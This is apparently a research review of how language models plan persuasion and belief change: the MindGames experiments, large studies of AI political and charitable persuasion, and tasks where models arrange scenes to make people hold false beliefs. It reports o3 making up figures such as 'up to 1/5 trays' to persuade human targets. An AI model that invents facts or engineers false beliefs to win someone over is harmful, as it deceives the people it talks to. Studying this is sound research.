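The menu changed several things at once, so its effect is hard to attribute. It reminds the model on every turn that it can ask questions, explains how the target settles ties, and lets the program read the form directly instead of having GPT-4o interpret a message. The example game is cleaner evidence because the model still had to persuade the same target in ordinary language. The model could copy the questions from the example, but not the facts to disclose, since the values and effects were different. If it copied the questions every time and then did as well as in the Revealed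 condition, it would win 78% of the time, so its actual win rate of 60% is compatible with copying.

### Eliciting and computing

These results make sense if the Hidden condition consists of two tasks. The persuader must first elicit what the target knows and values, then work out which disclosures would change its choice. Moore and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction and conclude that o3 is good at the second task but fails at the first.

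As a rough calculation, suppose that a persuader can win a Hidden game only after finding out everything on the Revealed screen, and that it then wins as often as in the Revealed condition. Since o3 won 65% of Revealed games and 6% of Hidden games, it would have found out what it needed in only about one Hidden game in eleven. People won 22% of Revealed games and 29% of Hidden games, so the same calculation gives them an impossible rate of about 130%. Their Revealed score therefore can't be a fair measure of how well they compute once they have the information. They may have ignored or misread the list on the screen, and might have taken in the same information more easily by asking for it.

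A persuader also needs to elicit information in the right order. o3 asked 4.7 questions per game and people asked 6.1, but the gap between their win rates is much larger. A question helps little if the persuader has already disclosed several facts, because the target can't forget them. It also helps little if it covers only part of what the persuader needs to know. In 2025, the models asked about everything in at most 23% of their Hidden games, while people did so in about 40%.

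The main dispute is whether failing to elicit the target's knowledge and values is a failure of theory of mind. Moore and colleagues argue that it is. They say knowing what to ask implies an accurate model of the target, because persuaders who represent the target as having its own knowledge and values will notice that they don't know what those are. They point out that people asked the right questions after reading the same instructions, which warned that the other player might not know everything and might have any set of preferences.

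The comparison with people isn't quite equal. People could play up to five games and learn from the earlier ones, and some started to win after their first game. The models began every game with no memory of previous ones. When o1-preview was shown one previous game, it won more often than people did, but the game it saw had been played perfectly, whereas people had only their own attempts to learn from. The fairest test would let models keep a record of their own earlier games, including the ones they lost.

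The variants also suggest that o1-preview can plan with another agent's beliefs and desires but often doesn't do so without a reminder. A planner that needs a reminder in every new situation would be of limited use, because in most conversations no one will provide one. The result is stronger evidence that o1-preview lacks a dependable planning theory of mind than that it has none at all.

### Other explanations for the failure

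The models might fail to gather information of any kind. *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* (2026) describes research on this wider problem, including tests of whether models detect ambiguous requests and studies of how they misuse software tools when instructions are unclear. The same fault may explain why a model doesn't ask a user which file to delete and why it doesn't ask a target what it values.

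When the other player was replaced with a screening system, which took out the language of minds, o1-preview still succeeded less often than it did with the example or the menu. If its trouble were specific to minds, it should have found an automated system easier. This is only weak evidence that the trouble is more general, since the sample was small and the system still had preferences and missing information under other names. The researchers also didn't give this variant to people. If people did much worse with the screening system than with "another player", that would suggest that they play the game using a way of thinking they reserve for minds.

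The Revealed condition doesn't settle the matter either. If it required a similar amount of planning to the Hidden condition, as the abstract of the 2025 paper says, a gap between the two would have to come from reasoning about mental states. But a persuader can win a Revealed game with a single message, and the body of the paper says that the Hidden condition involves planning over a much more complex space of actions. A better control would have the persuader first look up something unrelated to the target's mind. For example, the target's values could be on the screen while the effects of the proposals were in a database that the persuader had to query. If o3 queried the database before speaking but didn't question the target in the Hidden condition, its problem would have to do with minds.

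The 2026 paper accepts that the results could reflect limits in multi-step planning, working memory or keeping track of who knows what, and it does not claim to identify the mechanism from the scores.

Another possibility is that the target is too unlike an ordinary conversation partner. People usually volunteer what is relevant, so someone who hates the case for faster AI development will usually say so, but this target just repeats the facts. A language model has learned from conversations in which the other side helps, so it may rely on the target to raise objections, which the target never does. The target is scripted to offer to answer questions whenever a message contains no facts and no questions, but a persuader that discloses something in every message never sees this hint.

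Moore and colleagues reply that they made the target uncooperative on purpose, because a target that volunteers its preferences removes the need to elicit them. People also faced the same script. This is a good answer to the charge that the game is impossible, but it doesn't show that the script was equally strange to people and models. In 2026, the researchers acknowledged that the script may disadvantage persuaders who rely on cooperative cues, and then replaced the program with human targets.

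The rule for ties also makes the game harder. In the worked game, a person who heard that A was as good as C might well switch to A out of politeness, but the program needs a second fact. The rule was the same in the Revealed condition, where o3 won 65% of its games, so it can't explain why o3 did so much worse in the Hidden condition unless ties were much more of an obstacle there.

The same answer applies to GPT-4o's errors in labelling the messages. To check the labels, one person labelled 74 of the 9,088 messages that persuaders sent in the 2026 paper's three experiments. GPT-4o missed 8 of the 34 messages in which this person found a disclosure, and 3 of the 17 with a question. It almost never found a disclosure or question that wasn't there. Missing nearly a quarter of disclosures is a lot, but a persuader can see from the reply which facts have registered and repeat the others. The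 audit checked only whether a message disclosed anything, so GPT-4o might also have mistaken one fact for another. Its results don't show whether the error rate was higher for o3's dense sales talk than for people's plain statements. These errors probably lowered everyone's scores somewhat, but o3 won most of its Revealed games despite them, so they are unlikely to explain a drop to 6%.

Reluctance to withhold information can't be the main obstacle to winning, since o3 withheld enough to win in the Revealed condition. But a model might still lose because its training discourages it from keeping things from people. The persuader wins by keeping the target from finding out that it would be best off with B.

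### Winning by a simple rule

Moore and colleagues treat success above chance in the Hidden condition as the signature of planning theory of mind. This inference also has a weakness, because a persuader can win without finding out what the target values or which facts it lacks. It could ask the target which proposal it prefers, then tell it everything about that proposal and about A, and never mention the third. In the worked game, this leaves A with a score of 1 and B and C with 0, so the persuader wins. Even a persuader who asked nothing and guessed which rival to leave out would win that game half the time.

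The rule would fail in any game where one of the target's missing facts counts heavily against A. The 2026 paper notes that its baseline doesn't rule out such simple rules, and it doesn't report how often one would win across the 100 games the researchers used. The researchers could find out by running it on those games. If it won 30% of the time, people's average would no longer be evidence that they were doing anything more sophisticated.

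Some people seem to have played this way. Many of their questions were of the form "What is your top choice?" When the researchers stopped counting these, the share of games in which people asked about everything fell markedly, although people still asked more than the models did. A rule that ignores the target's values would also explain why seeing those values on screen didn't help.

Someone could arrive at the rule by thinking about the target's mind, since it makes sense to compare one's proposal with the listener's favourite and to avoid drawing attention to a stronger rival. But a person could also learn the rule by trial and error over five games and then follow it out of habit. The people who won every game are harder to explain this way, especially if the rule fails in some games, so they are the best evidence in the experiment that adults plan by modelling a mind.

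### Causal and associative "styles"

The 2026 paper offers a more ambitious interpretation, borrowing a distinction from Ho and colleagues, in which people have a causal style of theory of mind and o3 has an associative one. On this account, people represent the target's knowledge and values as causes of its choice, notice which of these they don't know, and ask about them, while o3 matches features of the situation to moves that usually go with successful persuasion, such as giving plenty of reasons.

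Moore and colleagues support this partly by saying that o3's behaviour changed less than people's between the conditions. That is true of questions, which rose from 3.4 to 6.1 for people when the target's mind was hidden, and from 3.3 to 4.7 for o3. But o3 also disclosed more facts when the target's mind was hidden, going from 4.0 to 5.3, while people disclosed about the same number in both conditions. Telling the target more when it knew less about the target was poor planning by o3, but it was still a change in behaviour.

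They also argue that association is enough to win in the Revealed condition, because a persuader can match the target's preferences to the available facts and assume that the target will endorse whatever satisfies its preferences best. But applying that assumption to facts the target hasn't heard yet means working out what it would choose if its beliefs were different, which requires a causal model. In the worked game, the persuader has to see that the fact about A's speed will only produce a tie, and that the facts about B would undo a win. o3 did this well in games with randomly drawn values and effects, so it is unlikely to have remembered the solutions.

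With everything on the screen, the game is arguably an arithmetic puzzle that can be solved without any grasp of minds. But a persuader in the Hidden condition faces the same puzzle after asking the two right questions. The Hidden condition adds the need to realise that there is something to find out, and a persuader can fail at that while still having a good causal model of how beliefs and values lead to choices.

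Under the 2026 paper's own criterion, an agent that does well only in the Revealed condition has a limited capacity for planning theory of mind. The claim that o3 shows no evidence of this capacity goes further than the criterion does. Saying that o3 is good at computing but bad at eliciting describes its results more accurately than calling it "associative", and doesn't depend on a claim about what o3 represents internally.

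The inconsistencies that Muchovej and colleagues found in GPT-4o fit its poor results in the Revealed condition. But their finding can't be extended to o1-preview and o3, which won more than three times as often in that condition.

### Newer models

The newest model tested was the April 2025 version of o3, and nobody appears to have published a rerun of the game on 2026 models. o1-preview mostly stopped failing when it was given one good example or a menu of options, and later training could easily have supplied something similar, so the 6% is a poor guide to what current models would do. Steady progress isn't a safe assumption either, because o3 did worse than the older o1-preview in both conditions, though the researchers may have prompted the models differently in the two sets of games.

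A high score from a newer model would need checking, because Moore and colleagues have published their code, their data and dialogues in which people win. The model may have learned from these to ask questions first and disclose little. Changing only the scenario would not reveal this, since the same strategy would still work. A researcher would have to change which strategy wins, for example by adding games in which the target should hear everything, or in which each question carries a penalty and only some are worth asking.

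## Persuading people

The program in the first MindGames experiment responded only to facts about the proposals. People also respond to many other things, so a persuader might persuade them without working out what they know or want. Moore and colleagues tested this in 2026 with two more experiments, in which people and OpenAI's o3 tried to persuade human targets in the Hidden and Revealed conditions.

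In the second experiment, targets had to act on values the researchers had made up, such as liking safety, disliking fast development and not caring about public trust. Targets earned a dollar for choosing the proposal that best fitted these values, and persuaders earned a dollar if the target chose theirs. In the third experiment, targets acted on their own values, which the researchers estimated by asking whether they wanted each attribute to increase, decrease or stay the same. Participants learned only afterwards whether they had been talking to a person or to o3. The table shows how often the target chose the persuader's proposal.

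| Experiment and condition | Human persuaders | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned values, Hidden | 34% of 44 games | 51% of 43 games |
| Assigned values, Revealed | 35% of 62 games | 66% of 35 games |
| Own values, Hidden | 37% of 57 games | 43% of 23 games |
| Own values, Revealed | 54% of 48 games | 94% of 18 games |

The gaps between o3 and people in the Hidden condition could be due to chance, but those in the Revealed condition were statistically significant. Even in the Hidden condition, o3 won far more often than its 6% against the program, and asked fewer questions. The next table gives averages per Hidden game.

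| Target | Questions, people | Questions, o3 | Facts disclosed, people | Facts disclosed, o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 6.1 | 4.7 | 2.5 | 5.3 |
| Person with assigned values | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 4.4 |
| Person with own values | 1.3 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 5.1 |

When targets had assigned values, o3 asked 2.2 questions per game if it had already been shown the answers and 0.4 if it hadn't. A planner would ask more questions when it didn't have the answers.

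### Replaying the conversations

To check whether the persuaders had picked the right facts, Moore and colleagues calculated what the program would have chosen in each conversation, given the same disclosures. In the Hidden condition of the second experiment, it would have chosen the persuader's proposal in only 2% of games (one of o3's and one of the human persuaders'). In the Revealed condition, it would have done so in 17% of o3's games and none of the human persuaders'. In the third experiment, o3 won 66% of its games overall and would have won 12% against the program, while human persuaders won 45% and would have won 4%.

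Nearly all of this persuasion therefore worked in ways that the program is built to ignore. Moore and colleagues conclude that an agent can persuade people without planning theory of mind, and the replay supports this well. The replay is much weaker evidence about what a persuader can do. Human persuaders mostly didn't bother to choose the right facts for human targets, even though they had shown against the program that they can when they have to.

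The replay also stops where the real conversation stopped. A person might agree to the persuader's proposal as soon as it tied with the current favourite, so the persuader would have no reason to supply the further fact that the program needs.

GPT-4o also missed some labels, but this can't explain much of the gap. In the audit, it detected a fact 26 times in 34. At that rate, it would detect both necessary facts only 58% of the time, and correcting for this would raise the 2% figure to about 4%.

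### Why people were easier to persuade

In the second experiment, the human target made the same choice the program would have made in 61% of games. In another 20%, the two choices differed but were equally good given the disclosed facts. The program keeps its earlier favourite in a tie, but nobody had told the human targets to do this. They may have gone along with the persuader because they saw no disadvantage in it.

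In the remaining 19%, the target's choice was better than the program's when judged by all the facts. The program always makes the best choice that the disclosed facts allow, so these targets made a choice that the disclosures did not support but that happened to be better for them. This can happen in the worked game from the previous section, where moving from C to A raises the target's true score from 0 to 1, although B would give it 2. Some targets may have trusted the persuader. Targets rarely reached the best proposal, and their bonuses averaged 9 cents, compared with 55 cents for persuaders.

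Persuaders won about 45% of all games in this experiment and would have won about 4% against the program. This difference is about equal to the share of games in which the target and the program disagreed, so nearly every disagreement must have favored the persuader. Ties account for roughly half of these disagreements.

The way a target settles ties also affects how often a persuader wins by chance. Suppose the target in the worked game settles every tie in the persuader's favour. The persuader then wins by mentioning A's effect on speed, unless it also gives both of B's advantages. It can also win without mentioning A's effect on speed if it says that C would reduce safety and doesn't mention B's advantages, since all three proposals then score 0. A persuader that stated two random facts would win this game about 35% of the time, and one that stated four about 45%. In the actual Hidden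 games, people disclosed about two facts and won 34% of the time, while o3 disclosed about four and won 51%. These rates are close to the calculated ones partly by coincidence, since the calculation uses a single game and real targets won't settle every tie this way. But the researchers compared all their results with a chance rate of 7.5%, which is probably much too low for human targets.

People also volunteer information. A target who asks "Which option should I pick to maximize environmental benefits?" has revealed a value without being asked. Moore and colleagues found that persuaders asked people fewer questions than they asked the program, but targets disclosed about as many facts in both cases. They argue that volunteered information can't be the whole explanation, because a persuader who used it to pick the right facts would have persuaded the program as well.

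Persuaders could also change what the target cared about. In one Hidden game about school lunches, the target preferred A because it gave students more choice. o3 replied that too many options lead children to pick less healthy food and throw more of it away, and the target switched to B. The program's preference for student choice would have stayed the same whatever o3 said.

In that argument, o3 made up a figure for wasted food, "up to 1/5 trays". In a game about ocean energy, o3 said that 2% of a project's revenue would pay for restoring kelp and coral. In another game, it promised towns a 2% royalty, and the target asked what it was 2% of. The program does not use such details, but they may make a proposal seem better researched to a person.

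Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 succeeded by flooding the conversation with information. Its messages averaged about 250 characters, compared with 80 to 100 for people. But their statistical controls don't support this explanation. The number of facts disclosed had no detectable relation to success in either experiment, and longer messages were associated with less success in the second. These controls are not decisive, because almost all the long messages came from o3 and the count of facts leaves out details that o3 invented.

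### The missing games

The researchers discarded a large share of the games. In the second experiment, they started with 413, lost 47 that were left unfinished, and excluded 182 because the target's first choice, made before any message arrived, was not the best one for the assigned values. In the third, they started with 422, lost 52, and excluded 224. They had planned for 200 games per condition, lowered this to 100 when too many participants dropped out, and ended with 18 to 62 per condition.

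The rule is sensible, since a target who ignores the assigned values can't show whether a persuader has appealed to them. But a target who guesses among three proposals will be right a third of the time. If a quarter of the targets followed their values and the rest guessed, half would pass the check, which is the share that passed in the second experiment. Half of the games kept would then involve targets who had guessed correctly.

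The third experiment has a worse problem. Only 41 of the 166 finished games with o3 as the persuader passed (25%), fewer than guessing would produce. The survey was therefore a poor measure of what these targets wanted. This also makes the experiment's replay hard to interpret, because the program acted on those survey answers.

Some results depend on the rule for excluding games. When the researchers kept the excluded games, o3's lead over people in the Hidden condition of the third experiment became significant, but the difference between its own Hidden and Revealed scores was no longer significant. Its lead in the Revealed condition held up either way in both experiments, although in the third it narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests. Keeping every game isn't clearly better, because some targets in the excluded games may have favoured the persuader's proposal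 from the start.

The first abstract, from February 2026, said that language models beat human persuaders "across all conditions", but the revised paper reports a significant advantage only in the Revealed condition. The data support the narrower claim that o3 was at least as persuasive as untrained people. The exact margins are unreliable: a score of 94% is 17 wins in 18 games, and even if the games were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 74% to 99%.

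### What makes models persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study in *Science*, gives better evidence of what moves people. In it, 19 models argued for positions on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants in Britain (42,357 individuals, since some took part more than once). Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of up to ten turns, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no such conversation. Depending on the model and the instructions, a conversation typically moved people by 7 to 12 points.

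The table shows how much various changes added. Post-training is any training after a model's initial training on text, and a reward model is a second model that scores possible replies.

| Change | Added persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with newer post-training from its developer | 3.50 |
| Reward model picks each reply, open models | 2.32 |
| Prompt to supply facts and evidence, instead of only "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.29 |
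| Ten times the computing power in initial training | 1.59 |
| Reward model picks each reply, developers' own models | 0.63 |
| Information about the participant | 0.43 |

The model always received the participant's initial rating and written explanation of it. Some versions added nine further items, such as age, party and political knowledge. No method of using this information added more than one point.

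Another prompt told the model to draw out the participant's views before arguing, a method political campaigners call deep canvassing. It did worse than the basic prompt. Elicitation was key to beating the MindGames program, but with people it may have taken up turns the model could have used for arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that people might respond less well to this kind of listening from a machine.

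Prompts that produced more checkable claims were generally more persuasive, with each extra claim associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. Because the researchers assigned prompts at random, this is better evidence than an ordinary correlation, but some of the effect may come from a more confident tone or a clearer structure. The claims didn't have to be accurate to persuade people. When the newer GPT-4o was told to focus on information, the share of its claims rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%. However, a model told to make things up was no more persuasive than one given the ordinary information prompt.

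The reward model is the closest thing in the study to a planner. At each turn, it used the conversation so far to predict how much each of at least 12 possible replies would change the participant's opinion, and sent the best one. Like Grace when she decided what to call out to Harold, it chose an intervention by its predicted effect, but it looked only one turn ahead. It learned to make these predictions from 56,283 earlier conversations. That training did not require it to represent beliefs and desires separately, so its success is not evidence that it did.

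### Why knowing the listener adds so little

Having information about the participant in advance helped by only 0.43 points, but a model without it could still learn about the participant during the conversation. The gain may therefore understate how well models use what they know about a mind, which makes the comparison with MindGames misleading.

A persuader may also gain little by tailoring arguments to each person. Suppose argument X would move half of an audience by 10 points and the other half by 8, while argument Y would move the first half by 8 and the second by 9. Using X on everyone moves people by 9 points on average. A persuader who picked the better argument for each person would average 9.5, and one who always picked the worse argument would average 8. Even a perfect model of the audience adds only half a point, because an argument that works on one person works nearly as well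 on another. Hackenburg and colleagues interpret their result as support for theories that people differ only slightly in how they respond to the same message. In MindGames, by contrast, a fact that persuades one target can put off the next, so knowing the target's values helps much more.

### Studies in which tailoring helped

The best-known result in favour of tailoring comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). Participants debated either a person or GPT-4, and some of these opponents received facts such as the participant's age and politics. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that the study had 900 participants, that GPT-4 with personal data succeeded 64.4% of the time, and that the odds of persuasion were 81.2% higher than for a human without such data. The two figures look like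 the same result, since 64.4 to 35.6 is odds of about 1.81 to 1. Comparing GPT-4 with the data to a human without it changes both the persuader and the information, so it doesn't show how much the information contributed. That requires comparing GPT-4 with and without the data.

Four studies by Matz and colleagues (2024), with 1,788 participants in total, better isolate the effect of tailoring. ChatGPT wrote messages to fit people's personality or political ideology, and these influenced people more than generic ones. According to *Tailored to you* (2026), the outcomes included how persuasive people found the messages and how much they were willing to pay or donate. People's opinion of a message is a poor measure of its effect. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments in which a chatbot's style changed how much people trusted it but did not consistently change how much they donated.

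In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) measured donations directly. Participants read a post for each of six cancer charities, then divided a ten-cent bonus between themselves and the charities. People wrote some of the posts, and GPT-4.5 wrote the others. Some posts were generic, some were tailored to the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to a very different reader. For example, an older religious conservative man might see a post meant for a young secular woman on the left.

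In the first experiment, with 658 participants, personalised posts raised no more than generic ones. In the second, with 642, personalised posts received 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for mismatched ones. The gain is real but comes to about a quarter of a cent per post, and it is doubtful that GPT-4.5's posts produced it. The researchers reused those posts from the first experiment and replaced only the human ones, asking writers to appeal to someone like themselves. The second experiment's gain is an average across the human and GPT-4.5 posts.

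Tailoring may also affect some outcomes and not others. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had models campaign for candidates before national elections. In Poland, removing personalisation made no significant difference to which candidate people said they would vote for. It did eliminate a 4.4-point rise in how likely one candidate's supporters said they were to vote, but the other candidate's supporters had shown no such rise even with personalisation. Facts mattered more in at least one case. In Canada, conversations in favour of Pierre Poilievre raised his support by 7.2 points, but by only 2.5 when the model had to avoid facts and evidence. Lin and colleagues found no such difference for his opponent, Mark Carney.

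Other experiments found little or no benefit. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither customised nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. In the political experiments in *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), personalisation looked like the most effective strategy in an after-the-fact analysis, but no longer did once a fourth experiment added a control group that received no personalised answers. The paper suggests that tailoring needs richer psychological information, such as personality or moral values, than the demographic facts most studies use.

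When tailoring a message doesn't make it more persuasive, this may also be because the model tailored it badly. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 wrote as a Democrat or a Republican for 4,955 Americans. Matching the voice to the reader's party made no significant difference overall, but readers identified the party behind the voice only 46% of the time. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts likewise warn against treating their earlier null result as proof that AI can't personalise.

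Together, these studies make it likely that tailoring helps a little on average. The estimate of 0.43 points, from a large, well-controlled study, deserves more weight than the striking figures from smaller studies, at least for political opinions and the kinds of information tested so far.

### What a persuasion score can measure

A persuader can score highly either by understanding each person or by having good arguments that work on nearly everyone, so a high score doesn't show how much insight it has into the target. Newer models may be better at both, and the score doesn't separate them. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found in experiments with 19,145 people that seven recent models beat standard campaign advertisements. This result is important for elections, but it doesn't measure theory of mind. Because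 a model can persuade people without understanding them individually, a developer can't rule out that it is dangerously persuasive by showing that it fails the Hidden condition against a program.

In a conversation, a model can adapt to what the person says. Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from it. Adaptation may explain this advantage, but a conversation also lasts longer and leaves room for more claims.

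A more informative test would give the same words to a different listener, and the mismatched charity posts are a simple version of this. In the second experiment, readers rated GPT-4.5's posts 4.93 on a seven-point scale when the posts suited them and 4.55 when they suited somebody else. The model must therefore have had some information about what appeals to different groups. But its generic posts scored 4.94, so this information gave it no advantage over writing for everyone, and it could have come from simple associations, such as between religious readers and talk of faith.

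The equivalent test for conversations would be to show one target the messages o3 had written for another with different values. If the messages worked just as well, o3 could not have been relying on what it knew about the target it wrote them for. The targets would need to respond to different arguments, as the MindGames program does, and also answer like people. Moore and colleagues predict that human persuaders would regain their lead over o3 with targets who examine each argument carefully, but they have not yet tested this.

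## Changing beliefs by acting rather than talking

A planner can also change someone's beliefs by controlling what they see instead of arguing with them. Grace could have corrected Harold's belief about the food truck by getting him to look out of the south window. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can plan this kind of intervention. Its tasks involve no conversation, so a model can't succeed with long messages or invented figures.

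### Moving people and laptops

Each task takes place in a government building, a hospital, a hotel, a military base or a wedding reception. All the people, objects and containers start in one room. The model receives a list of goals for what certain people should believe and where people and things should end up, and a limited number of steps to achieve them. It can take six actions: send a person into a room, send a person out to an individual room where they see nothing that happens elsewhere, move an object to another room, put an object in a container, take it out, or change one of its properties, such as a laptop's charge.

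A program uses fixed rules to work out what each person believes. Everyone in a room sees what happens there, and anyone elsewhere keeps their old beliefs. People who come back to a room see whatever is in plain view, but not what is inside containers. The tasks build on ExploreToM, a program from *Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) that composes stories from similar actions and searches for those that make a model answer questions about beliefs incorrectly. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 9% on one type of story. In ExploreToM, a model reads what happened and has to infer what Olivia believes, whereas in the new tasks it is given the belief Olivia should have and has to act to bring it about.

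In one practice task, Olivia must end up in the conference room, believing that a laptop is in the desk drawer when it is really in the filing cabinet. Suppose that everything starts in the conference room. These five moves achieve the goal:

| Move | Where the laptop is | Where Olivia thinks it is |
|---|---|---|
| Put the laptop in the drawer | Drawer | Drawer |
| Send Olivia to an individual room | Drawer | Drawer |
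| Take the laptop out of the drawer | In plain view | Drawer |
| Put the laptop in the cabinet | Cabinet | Drawer |
| Bring Olivia back | Cabinet | Drawer |

Olivia has to leave after the laptop goes into the drawer, so that she sees it there, and before it goes into the cabinet, so that she doesn't see it moved. She can return only because the cabinet hides the laptop. In another practice task, the goal is for her to believe that the laptop's charge is 50 when it is 100. Anyone in the room can see the charge, so she and the laptop must end up in different rooms.

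Olivia's belief about the laptop is a first-order belief, and a belief about what someone else believes is a second-order belief. Suppose the planner's goal is for Liam to think that Olivia believes the laptop is in the drawer, when she knows it is in the cabinet. The planner can put the laptop in the drawer while both of them watch, send Liam away, and then move it to the cabinet in front of Olivia. Liam assumes that nothing has changed, so he is wrong about both where the laptop is and what Olivia believes.

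The 24 base goals cover beliefs of both orders. Using each one in all five settings gives 120 tasks. Another 320 tasks combine two base goals and 160 combine three, for a total of 600. Of these, 440 require a false belief and 160 require a true one, such as making Olivia believe that the laptop is in the break room when it really is there.

### GPT-5 and the human group

The researchers recruited 40 people through Prolific and paid them about £9 an hour. Each person attempted 15 tasks, so together they covered all 600 once. In a pilot, people had done surprisingly badly with a text version similar to the one the models used. The researchers suspected the format was unfamiliar, so in the main study they showed people a picture of the rooms and let them drag people and objects around. Participants first had to pass two practice tasks, with up to five attempts at each, and the researchers excluded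 anyone who later failed both attention checks.

The table shows the share of tasks each group or model passed. The true-belief figures follow from the variances and differences the paper reports.

| | True-belief tasks | False-belief tasks |
|---|---|---|
| People | 89.4% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 79.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.4% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 76.9% | 36.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 33.6% |
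| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 85.6% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 88.1% | 0.2% |

GPT-5 passed 82% of the 600 tasks, compared with 64% for people, and was the only model to outperform them. Its lead comes entirely from the false-belief tasks, since it did about as well as people on the others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 7 points behind people on the false-belief tasks, a gap that could be due to chance, while the other models were clearly behind. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones probably do better.

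The human score is hard to interpret. Nearly every adult understands that Olivia can be wrong about where a laptop is if she didn't see it move, so people who failed probably lost track of something or lost patience. The practice tasks and the pictures should have raised their scores, but they had only one attempt at each task, and Slater and colleagues note that people with more expertise or motivation might do better.

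Extra goals made the tasks harder for people and for the stronger models. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, each additional base goal multiplied the odds of passing a false-belief task by about 0.41. That would lower a 70% chance of success to 49% with one more goal and to 28% with two more.

The researchers also found that models' scores varied more between settings than people's did, and suggested that models may rely more on associations between words than on a single general ability. The standard deviation across the five settings was 3 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6 for Claude Opus 4.1, about 5 for GPT-5 and about 1 for people. But with 120 tasks per setting, a model that was equally good everywhere could show a standard deviation of up to 3.5 points by chance if it passed 82% of tasks, and 4.6 points if it passed half. Much of the models' variation between settings could therefore be noise, and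 people's consistency stands out more. The setting probably matters a little, because across all the models tasks were easier in the hotel and harder at the wedding than in the government building.

### Answering and acting on the same tasks

Each task also has a question version with the same structure, in which the model reports an agent's beliefs instead of acting to produce them. Comparing the two versions of each task shows whether a model that can answer the question can also act to produce the belief. The table covers the 440 false-belief tasks.

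| Model | Passed question version | Passed acting version | Passed both | Question only | Acting only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% | 132 | 238 | 16 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% | 134 | 222 | 26 | 58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% | 183 | 172 | 26 | 59 |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% | 276 | 62 | 74 | 28 |

Of these four models, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on the questions and worst at acting, while GPT-5 did the reverse. Choosing a model by its question scores would therefore have meant choosing the weakest planner.

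The scores for individual tasks are only slightly more informative. Claude Opus 4.1 passed the acting version of 38% of the tasks whose questions it had answered correctly, and of 31% of those it had answered incorrectly. For GPT-5, the figures are 82% and 73%. Slater and colleagues summarise this relationship with a measure they call normalised failure lift:

lift = [P(acting fails | question fails) − P(acting fails)] / [1 − P(acting fails)]

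The lift is 0 if a model that fails the question is no more likely than usual to fail the acting version, and 1 if it always fails it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed the acting version of 52.5% of all tasks and 69.4% of the tasks whose questions it answered incorrectly, so its lift is (0.694 − 0.525) / 0.475, or about 0.36. The lift was 0.32 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.15 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.09 for GPT-5.

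GPT-5 produced the right beliefs in 74 tasks where it had failed to report them, which seems odd. The researchers don't know why, but suggest that training models to act as agents may help them with tasks presented in that form. Another possible reason is that a planner chooses what happens. It can make Olivia's beliefs easy to follow by sending her to an individual room and leaving her there while it moves everything else, whereas a model answering a question has to follow whatever happens in the story.

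GPT-5's three-point advantage at acting could also be due to chance, and it reversed on larger tasks. On another 240 false-belief tasks with four or five base goals, GPT-5 passed 69% of the question versions and 58% of the acting versions.

These results greatly reduce what we can infer about planning from an attribution test. A very low score is still informative, since the two Haiku models passed 10% or less of the question versions and almost none of the acting versions. But among models that answer about 80% of the questions correctly, the score doesn't show which ones can use their answers to plan.

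*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mismatch in a different kind of task. It places teams of agents in a simulated house, where each agent has private information and can send only a limited number of messages. A team passes if it gets the house into the required state. At the end, the researchers ask each agent what the others know. The table shows average success over three runs for three of the seven models.

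| Model | Standard tasks, acting | Standard tasks, answering | Hard tasks, acting | Hard tasks, answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |

On the standard tasks, Gemini-Pro was better at acting than at answering, while o3 did the opposite. On the hard tasks, all three models did much worse at acting but better at answering. The acting scores were low partly because the program that wrote the hard tasks worked mostly from examples that models had failed. The answering scores may have risen because agents that accomplish little leave fewer changes to keep track of.

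Models may also fail to act on what they can report for reasons unrelated to theory of mind. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, navigate a grid with walls, a key and a locked door. In three of the failures they describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and still chose to walk into it. The same weakness could explain some of the failures by Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude models.

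Those models did achieve the physical parts of their goals, such as where the laptop should end up, more often than the beliefs. But this doesn't settle whether beliefs were the difficulty, because a false belief depends on the order of the moves and a final location usually doesn't. A better control would replace Olivia with a camera. The model would have to get a photograph of the laptop on the desk and then move the laptop. If it failed at this as often as it failed with Olivia, its problem would be with ordering actions, not with beliefs.

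### What a model needs in order to succeed

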